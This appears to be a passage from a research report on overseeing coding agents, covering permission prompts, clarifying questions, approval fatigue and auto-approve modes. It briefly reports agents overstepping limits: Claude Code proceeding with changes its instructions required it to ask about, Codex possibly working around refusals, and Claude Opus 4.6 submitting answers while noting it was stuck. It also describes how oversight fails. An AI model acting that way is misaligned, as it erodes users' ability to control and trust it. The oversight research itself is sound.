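| Average time on decisions and rule-writing | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over the 18 actions. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor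 guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

### Why the participants' own rules did worse

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule fixes where the checkpoint will be but leaves the decision open. When prompted, participants approved 133 of 199 overreach actions. Only 15 more went through automatically under "allow".

Rules that settled the decision beforehand ("allow" and "never") blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered, or 67%, compared with 33% under "ask". People chose which rules to write, so this isn't a fair test of "never" against "ask", but it does show that the loss of protection came mainly from the prompts.

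It is harder to explain why this group approved so much more when prompted. Cautious people may have written "never" and so received fewer prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer the rest. That could raise the approval rate per prompt, but it can't explain the overall result, which counts all seven actions for all 35 participants. The automatic approvals can't explain it either, because even if all 15 had been blocked, the total would have reached only 46%.

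Yan assigned some of this group after the random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger among the randomised participants. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that a safeguard was already in place. Participants weren't asked for their reasons, so this is a guess.

Participants' initial choice of "ask" is easier to understand. Someone writing a rule about spending doesn't know that the day will bring both a necessary $35 ride and an unrequested lounge pass. "Never" would block the ride, and "allow" would let the agent buy the pass. The moments for human intervention in a coding run are hard to list in advance for the same reason. With private information, every action in the script was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but participants couldn't know that, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

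Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it, and turning repeated decisions into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient. A narrow rule that settles a decision also keeps a long run from waiting for an answer. If the agent tries to email a guest at midnight, an "ask" rule stalls the run until morning, while a "never" rule blocks the email and lets the agent continue with the rest of the upgrade.

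One scripted day can't show how much harm the weaker blocking would do. The money and messages weren't real, and participants may be more careful with their own. Yan also defined overreach by the assigned task, and people sometimes welcome help they didn't ask for. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 30 allowed the call to the airport, which may have been sensible. But participants who wrote rules approved 24 of 56 overreach actions after saying before the task that the assistant should never do such things. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, and others may have just clicked through.

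The participants also wrote their four broad rules only once, in a session of about 11 minutes, and couldn't revise them after an unwelcome purchase. Over several months, people might write narrower rules and recover the time spent writing them, or they might tire of the prompts and switch everything to "allow". The results also may not apply to developers, who can write rules about specific commands and folders and know more about what those commands do.

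## When the agent decides to stop and ask

The developer in Colorado could not have written a rule about time zones before the upgrade, but the agent could have asked her about them after reading the old bookings. An agent-initiated stop is a pause that the agent chooses, to ask a question or seek confirmation. Claude Code, for example, gives the model a tool for asking the user questions.

Such a stop may look much like a permission prompt to the developer, since work halts in both cases until she replies. But the harness issues a permission prompt whenever a tool call matches a rule, even if the model is sure the call is right. An agent's own question isn't tied to a tool call, so it can be about anything the agent has noticed, such as whether the old bookings are in local time, and it can come before the agent has proposed any edit. Unlike a permission prompt, which the agent can't skip,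 the question depends on the agent deciding to ask it.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The usual way for an agent to decide whether to ask goes back to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to add meetings to the calendar. LookOut estimated from a message's text the probability that the user wanted this service. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted the service and another if not, weighted the values by the probability of each case, and had the program pick the option with the highest expected value. As a result, LookOut did nothing when the probability was below a lower cut-off, acted when it was above an upper one, and asked when it was in between.

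A coding agent in the middle of a task usually has to choose between acting on a guess and asking, so only the upper cut-off matters. Let q be the chance that the guess is wrong, L the loss that asking would avoid if it is, and C the cost of asking, including the wait. Acting on the guess costs q × L on average, while asking costs C whether or not the guess was right. The agent should therefore ask when

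q × L > C

This is Horvitz's comparison between asking and acting, with his separate values reduced to one loss and one cost.

Suppose fixing a wrong time zone would take 60 minutes and asking about it would take 3. If the agent estimates a 10% chance that it has the wrong time zone, the expected loss from carrying on is 6 minutes, so it should ask. The break-even point is 3/60, or 5%, so an agent that estimates the chance at 2% expects to lose only 1.2 minutes and carries on. If the real chance was 10%, carrying on took 3 minutes longer on average than asking would have.

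If the developer is asleep and won't reply for eight hours, C is 480 minutes. That is more than the hour of rework, so under the rule the agent should go ahead however doubtful its guess is. This is reasonable if an hour of rework is all that's at stake. But if the agent is about to email 300 guests, and a mistake would do harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work, it should wait for the reply unless q is below 4.8%.

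L covers only the loss that an answer would prevent. Asking prevents no loss if the user doesn't know the answer, and very little if she would have spotted the mistake a minute later. C depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action by the software is worse for the user when she is concentrating on something else.

### What the agent can do instead of waiting

The agent can often make its guess easy to reverse. In the hotel project, it could put the time zone in a single setting, mention the assumption at the top of its summary and continue. If changing the setting later takes 5 minutes, L falls from 60 to 5, and even a guess with a 50% chance of being wrong loses an average of 2.5 minutes, less than a 3-minute question. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the software is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened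 the right week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. The time zone setting is no longer easy to change once the agent has rewritten the stored bookings to match it.

The agent can also ask its question and do other work while it waits for an answer. If it has two hours of documentation and unrelated tests to get through, and the developer replies within two hours, the agent loses no working time and the developer spends only the time she needs to answer.

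Batching questions saves some of that time. Suppose the developer needs 2 minutes after each interruption to remember where the project stood, and 1 minute to answer each question. Five separate questions then take 15 minutes, while five questions asked together take 7. But the agent must hold its early questions until later ones come up, and it may build on guesses in the meantime. It can't ask everything at the start either, because agents find many gaps only by working on the task. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests whether agents can clarify a client's incomplete requirements, takes a middle course. Its prompt tells the agent to inspect the existing material first, allows it to group closely related questions, and warns it against opening with a generic questionnaire.

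An agent can also put a time limit on its question. LookOut withdrew its offer if the user didn't respond, and it waited longer when it calculated that she probably wanted the service. A coding agent could go ahead with its best guess after 20 minutes without a reply, which would suit an edit to the code but not an email to a guest.

### Why agents and users stop in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how often these stops happen in real use, comparing questions and interruptions across 500,000 Claude Code sessions of varying complexity. To find the reasons, the researchers sampled 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Claude analysed each pause or interruption along with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons. The researchers then merged some groups and edited their names.

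On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did. The most common reasons were these:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical context it lacked | 32% |
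| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up an unclear or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic suggests that the increase in questions shows that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It may, but complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent that asked at random would probably ask more often on them too. Some of the stops involved little judgement, such as those where the agent lacked a password and couldn't continue. The largest group of interruptions is more informative, because in at least some of them the user knew something that Claude Code needed and had not asked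 for.

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before it changes anything, may also affect the counts. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. If Claude misunderstood why a user interrupted it during a session, it could well misunderstand again when classifying the interruption.

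Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 coding-agent users recruited through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. When asked where they wanted an agent to check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that many developers want agents to ask what they meant, as well as to request approval for dangerous actions.

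### Whether agents notice what is missing

Usage records can't show the questions that an agent should have asked but didn't. Researchers can find these questions by removing information from a task, so that they know what is missing.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 reports of software problems, leaving out details such as code snippets and error messages. Another model played the user and used the full report to answer the agents' questions. When required to ask questions, all six models tested as agents solved significantly more of the shortened tasks than they did without asking, with an improvement of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it achieved with the full reports.

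The agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them full and shortened reports at random. When the prompt said only that they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the shortened reports and asked unnecessarily on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt said that asking was critical to success, it told the two kinds of report apart better, and those figures fell to 18% and 3%. The same wording led Llama 3.1 70B to ask unnecessarily on 93% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording.

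The models also differed in how well they used their questions. In the test where asking was compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know.

These models are now old, and the gaps were visible from the start. HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, is a harder test in which many gaps surface only during the work. Agents could question a simulated person, who supplied missing information only when asked about one of the planted gaps. With complete information, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 5% to 39%. On software engineering tasks, the range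 fell from 67% to 85% with complete information to 1% to 9% when they had to ask.

These success rates understate how well the agents ask, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time will find all four in a task only about 14% of the time. The share of gaps uncovered is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% on the database tasks but only 35% on the software tasks, where about a quarter of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered 14% and 24%, respectively.

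When the GPT models failed, they were typically confident in a wrong belief and so rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at detecting gaps but often did nothing about them. In 45% of its failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models have probably improved. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench ranking puts Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra third with 65.32. These scores may not be directly comparable with the earlier percentages, but 79.67 is higher than any score the four earlier models got when they had to ask. Better harnesses may account for some of the improvement. In a follow-up to the benchmark, Trinh, Luu and colleagues note that their first results came from a harness called SWE-Agent, and that complete harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex have appeared since.

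Training can make an agent better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. If we ignore the final reward, asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap, since 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. That cut-off stays the same regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do or whether the user is available to answer.

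Another approach is to filter the questions. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions whose answers would change how the code behaves. This fits the rule above, because a question can't prevent any loss if every answer leads to the same program. With the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did and better balanced finding them with avoiding unnecessary ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software tasks, also warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because irrelevant answers clutter the model's context.

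The simulated users in *Ambig-SWE* and HiL-Bench reply whenever the agent asks, so the experiments test whether an agent notices a gap, but not whether it weighs the gap against a 13-hour wait.

### Learning when a particular developer wants to be asked

Two developers may want very different amounts of involvement in the same project. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that uses a developer's decisions to learn when to involve her.

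Hedwig saves the developer's corrections and instructions as short notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt in later tasks. In a demonstration, the agent stopped to ask how a new function should receive its input. It didn't ask again in a related task, because the prompt now contained the developer's guidance.

Her approvals and refusals also train a small statistical model, which runs outside the agent and gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on 13 features of the action, such as the size of the change, how often she has refused similar ones, whether it affects security, and the agent's stated confidence. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went through silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went through, but Hedwig flagged them for her to inspect afterwards, and anything below 0.20 had to wait for her decision. Each of her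 decisions adjusts the model's weights, so three refusals on one file make a pause there more likely. Fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, take priority over the score.

The software imposes most of Hedwig's pauses, and the agent initiates the rest. The end-of-session summary counts the two types separately, so the developer can see whether the interruptions came from strict settings or from the agent's own uncertainty.

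Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total, using made-up decisions from a cautious and a permissive developer. Another AI model judged that the cautious developer would want to see 4 of the changes and the permissive one none. Hedwig paused 6 times for the cautious developer, including for all 4 of those changes, and 4 times for the permissive one. Claude Code, with the cautious developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about only 2 of the 4. It went ahead with two changes that its instructions explicitly required it to ask about. With the permissive developer's preferences, it correctly asked nothing.

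The comparison excluded Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, and each condition ran only once, with no real users. It is at most weak evidence that software can enforce preferences that an agent overlooks when they are given only as instructions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. A developer who clicks "allow" because she is tired would be teaching Hedwig to involve her less. Hedwig could also let actions through because the agent is overconfident. In all three simulated developer profiles that Shukla and colleagues used to illustrate the learning, the agent's stated confidence came to count more towards letting an action through.

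### When the agent is confidently wrong

An agent that decides for itself when to ask has to estimate q, and agents' estimates tend to be too low. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict their own success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews done afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work produced the most accurate probabilities.

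*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the observed success rate under all three methods it tested. Higher confidence still tended to go with success, so the scores were useful for ranking. A developer with time for five questions could therefore have the agent ask about its five least confident guesses.

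The harness could also correct the estimates from past results. Suppose that when an agent puts q at 0.02, it is wrong 10% of the time. The harness can substitute 0.1, and in the example with 60 minutes of rework the agent will now ask. It will ask ten questions for every mistake it catches, spending 30 minutes to save an hour. But if such guesses are wrong only 3% of the time, saving the same hour would take about 100 minutes of questions. Under the rule, the agent then doesn't ask, and the occasional mistake is missed. The correction can't pick out that mistake, because the agent reports the same confidence when it is right.

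The time-zone error is even harder to catch this way, because the agent may never have treated its choice of UTC as a guess. Even a q of 0.02 would have justified a 3-minute question if the agent had identified that a wrong date could lose a guest her room and had counted that as 600 minutes of work, since the expected loss would have been 12 minutes. But it lacked the information that the front desk reads every date in local time, so it could identify neither the mistake nor its consequences.

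An agent may also fail to stop when it has good reason to, as many did in Chen and colleagues' experiments with planted faults. During a long run, it may even lose track of an instruction to ask.

An agent's questions can still catch problems that no rule written beforehand would cover, which is a good reason to train agents to ask them. But an agent that needs human help because it has misjudged a situation may, for the same reason, fail to ask for it. Anthropic therefore recommends agent-initiated stops as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. If the developer comes back in the morning to a finished upgrade and no questions, she can't tell whether the agent had nothing to ask or filled the gaps with guesses. She could have it list its assumptions, but it would leave out any it didn't recognise as assumptions.

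## How well people judge approval requests

A permission prompt appears whether or not the agent suspects it might be wrong, unlike a question the agent chooses to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined. But how well they protect against mistakes depends on how well the developer judges each request.

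### What a useful approval requires

Requiring approval prevents harm only if the person would refuse a harmful request. To do that, she has to notice the request, understand what the action will do, know whether it fits the task, and be willing to say no.

Suppose the hotel agent has chosen UTC and written a short program to convert the stored bookings. It asks for permission to run "python3 fix_dates.py". The program will rewrite every booking in the database specified in the project's settings, which a colleague changed to the live database last week.

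The developer has answered thirty prompts since lunch, most of them to rerun tests, and may click "allow" before she has read the file name. The name alone doesn't tell her what the program does. If she opened the file, she would see that it rewrites bookings, but she would have to decide whether the library upgrade she asked for includes changing stored data. She would also have to remember what her colleague did to the settings. Even if she is uneasy, she may approve the request because it is ten to six, the agent has been right all day, and refusing means working out what it should do instead.

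If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, the reviewer stops about 66% of harmful commands (0.9⁴). A prompt that made every command clear would raise that only to about 73%, because she could still overlook the command, misjudge the task or give in.

Complaints about agents regularly involve opaque commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and in 80 the user had let actions through automatically. In one real case, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. The prompt also let the user allow the editing command from then on without being asked.

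A short command can do more than its text shows. For example, "cargo build", which compiles a program written in the language Rust, can also run scripts that came with the project's libraries. A malicious script could copy the user's private login key while the prompt showed only "cargo build". We can't use these reports to estimate how often prompts fail, since hardly anyone posts about a prompt that worked.

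### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 5 requests in every 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%. Someone who refuses 30 in 1,000 approves 97%, whether those 30 include all the harmful requests or none. The rise from 93% over five months is no better evidence, because the agents and the commands they asked to run also changed during that time.

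Users of the same product refuse plans 13 times as often as commands, so they are evidently willing to say no to Claude. A plan is easier to judge because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Refusing it also wastes little effort, since the work hasn't begun.

Even so, people have more reasons to reject a plan than a single action. A developer may prefer another design, but she will rarely care how the agent reruns the tests. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how many harmful plans people catch. To measure that, researchers have to plant a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command.

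Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Almost half of users had given up most of their protection if these are shares of all users, or about a quarter if they are shares of those who had written a rule. With a Python rule in place, the hotel developer would not have seen the request to run "fix_dates.py".

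In addition, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so it had a reason to choose unflattering ones. But they record what people did with their settings, which makes them harder to dismiss than opinions. Because of these bypasses, the 97% covers only the prompts that people still received.

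### What browser and phone warnings taught

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences. Psychologists call this habituation, and it is probably one cause of approval fatigue. A developer who has allowed the same test command eight times without a problem has learned that the ninth prompt isn't worth reading. The developer is then also less likely to read a later prompt for a new command, because it appears in the same box with the same two buttons.

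Security researchers encountered this problem long before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier studies of it. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs almost automatically when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few phone users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, or understood them. But a large field study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design.

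Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging experiment by Anderson and colleagues, which also found that people habituate less to warnings whose appearance changes. The makers of coding agents could vary the appearance of approval prompts, but this would only help developers notice them. As Salerno and colleagues observe, the phone studies were about access to protected resources, such as a user's contacts, whereas an agent chooses its commands as it works. The developer has to work out both what a command would do and whether it belongs to the task she gave.

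### What 203 developers say they do

In a survey published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues asked developers how they review an agent's work. They recruited current users of coding agents over five weeks in August and September, offering $6 each, and received 583 submissions. After they removed incomplete and duplicate answers, failed attention checks and five respondents that identified themselves as bots, 461 remained. They then dropped 251 completed in under 13 minutes, about half the time that test participants needed. They dropped seven more after reading suspicious answers by hand, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which left 203.

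The 203 who remained came from 25 countries, though 64% lived in the United States. Half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

Most of them wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). These preferences tended to match problems they had already had. Of those who had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to pause over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Of those who had stepped in because it used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to pause when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. There was no clear link of this kind for risky commands.

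People who carefully review the code their agents write aren't necessarily careful with approval requests. About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of that code. Of these 105 people, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the less careful code reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

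The 61% includes people who approve just one type of action without close review, and that type may carry little risk. Across all respondents, the share who did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Still, a command can do damage that never appears in the code, and only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did. People who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with more safeguards.

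Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without close review. They suggest that experienced users may rely less on prompts because they watch the agent's output and interrupt it. The survey can't test this explanation, or show whether people learned of the risks before they began approving actions without close review.

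Supervision is also tiring. Although 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding code they hadn't written, tracking changes across files and sessions, and not knowing whether the output was correct. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to admit this (a correlation of 0.22).

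Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 developers who gave usable answers, 66% wanted more reliable work, 35% wanted to see what the agent does and why, 34% wanted to limit what it can touch, and 19% wanted to be able to undo its mistakes. At least one of the last three was mentioned by 59%. These developers also wanted better tools around the model, so a better model alone would not be enough for them.

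The survey responses are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of unread approvals could be higher. The survey also didn't ask which commands people had already exempted from prompts. The screening may have removed some honest respondents who read fast and kept some answers written by AI.

### What permission decisions depend on

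In an October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues looked at how people decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 people about the patterns they found. Of those 115, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Decisions depended on the action's risk and reach, whether it suited the task, how familiar the agent was, and where it was running. Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to allow read-only actions, and 82% were more willing if the agent was in an isolated environment. When a request didn't match the task, 67% were less likely to grant it. Many also had fixed limits. For example, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it act as the machine's administrator.

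These criteria are sensible, but people can apply them only if they read the request. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Some looked mainly at the file named in the request, others at the command or title. People said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) and with unexpected requests (64%). The request to run "fix_dates.py" would not prompt extra care for either reason, because the file looks like an ordinary program and the agent has been running programs all day.

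A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after a while the requests looked alike and "I stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. A third interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

Because of answers like these, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Twenty clicks on "allow" may only mean that the developer had a deadline. It would be safer to wait until no command is pending and then ask her whether she wants a standing rule.

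Refusals are ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but continued the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Someone who denies a request to read a password file may want to block access to that file only, or may want the agent to give up any approach that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users specify which they mean. Without that choice, refusing offers less protection than it appears to, and people have less reason to refuse.

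### Asking less often

Yan's experiment with a simulated day of errands gives no sign that people judge approval requests better when they get fewer of them, even though they can give each one more thought. Participants approved slightly more of the overreach when an AI model had already dealt with some of the harmless requests than when they answered every prompt themselves.

Yan's experiment shows that removing harmless requests isn't enough to make people refuse the rest. But the sessions were hardly long enough for people to grow tired, so the experiment doesn't test this remedy on tired people, for whom it would matter most.

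The way a tool reduces prompts also matters. An "always allow" button reduces them by widening what the agent may do, and Wang, Li and Tian point out that these permissions accumulate and nothing narrows them again. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets commands run without a prompt but keeps their changes separate from the user's real files until she reviews and accepts them. It interrupts her only when a program tries to reach something sensitive. With the malicious library, she would see a request to read her private key instead of a request to run "cargo build", and she could answer it without knowing anything about the library.

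On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, they noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's review. These results don't establish that a tired user would spot a bad change in that review. YoloFS also covers only files, so it could not hold back changes that "fix_dates.py" made to a live database on another machine.

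### Showing what an action will do

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information leads to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each judge 12 requests, six of them harmful, from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. In one scenario, the user had said an outside auditor should receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file containing the raw invoices.

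Each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt. The results for three of them were as follows, with workload measured by a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean more effort:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
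| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |

A fourth version linked the relevant earlier steps to the pending action. It reduced harmful approvals to 24.2%, but its advantage over the log could be due to chance.

When people had more information, they approved fewer harmful requests and only slightly fewer harmless ones, so they weren't just refusing more of everything. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. That is reassuring, because in earlier research that Hossain and colleagues cite, an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence.

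However, the groups were small, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Half the requests were harmful, far more than a developer would meet in practice, so participants had a reason to keep looking for problems. Even under these favourable conditions, participants with the full log approved about a third of the harmful requests.

The extra detail also takes time to read. At the median speeds in the experiment, forty short prompts would take about 11 minutes and forty with the full log about 26. A developer spending that long would probably go back to skimming. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense for the few actions that could do serious harm, and cutting the number of routine prompts would leave time to read the detailed ones.

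Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts also say whether an action can be undone, and how. A prompt for the hotel program might then read "changes 41,000 bookings in the live database; no backup since Sunday". To produce that line, the harness would have to determine what the program does, perhaps by running it on a copy of the database first. Wu and colleagues also recommend previews of an action's effects, but they leave open whether, for coding agents, previews improve decisions or only make people more confident.

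### Approving the plan instead

Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one larger one. The developer makes it before work begins, while the task is fresh in her mind. It also gives her a chance to catch a misunderstanding of the task, which is the reason developers most often give for stepping in. Wu and colleagues therefore advise agents to confirm the goal and scope at the start.

Anthropic's 39% figure is the best evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that runs with an approved plan do less harm. Testing that would require an experiment in which researchers plant a danger in some plans, or one that compares runs with and without plan approval.

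A plan also can't include what the agent hasn't discovered yet. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted it to check in when it departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the others. Such a check catches visible departures. But if the hotel agent's plan had included the line "convert stored bookings to the new date format", the developer could reasonably have approved it, and "fix_dates.py" would have followed the plan exactly. The plan would not have mentioned UTC, because the agent hadn't read the old bookings yet. It would not have mentioned the live database either, because only the developer's colleague knew about the settings.

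## How auto-approve modes work

Once the developer has approved a plan, the agent still has hundreds of tool calls to make, and someone or something has to decide which of them may run. Auto-approve modes, which spare her from approving each call, come in four kinds:

- Allow rules name actions that may run without a prompt, such as one test command or edits in one folder.
- A sandbox is a restricted area that the operating system enforces. The agent may do anything inside it, but it can't change files elsewhere or, usually, reach the internet.
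- Full bypass lets every call run.
- Review by a model gives the decision to a second AI model, which checks calls before they run.

| | Who decides | On what information | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow rules | The person, before the run | The tool, command or folder that the rule names | Answering prompts for everything else |
| Sandbox | Whoever sets the boundary, before the run | Which files and networks an action can reach | Approving steps outside the boundary and reviewing changes inside it |
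| Full bypass | The agent | Whatever it has read so far | Interrupting, and reviewing the result |
| Review by a model | A second model, during the run | The proposed action, the user's messages and a written policy | Settling what the reviewer won't allow, and reviewing the result |

Allow rules are the most predictable kind of auto-approval, since the same command always gets the same answer. Cursor, a coding tool company, recommends its Allowlist mode for a small set of trusted, repeated actions. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode has a ready-made set of rules that lets file edits and common file commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Its "don't ask" mode refuses everything the rules don't allow, so an unattended run never waits for an answer. But users tend to write rules that are too broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review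 of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python".

Codex relies mainly on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual setting lets the agent edit files and run commands in the project folder with the network off, and requires it to ask before going beyond those limits. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues use as an illustration, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. A sandbox limits damage even when nobody has judged the command correctly. However, it doesn't distinguish right edits from wrong ones, so the hotel agent could still write UTC into the code. Anthropic also considers sandboxes laborious to maintain, because the user has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks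 the isolation.

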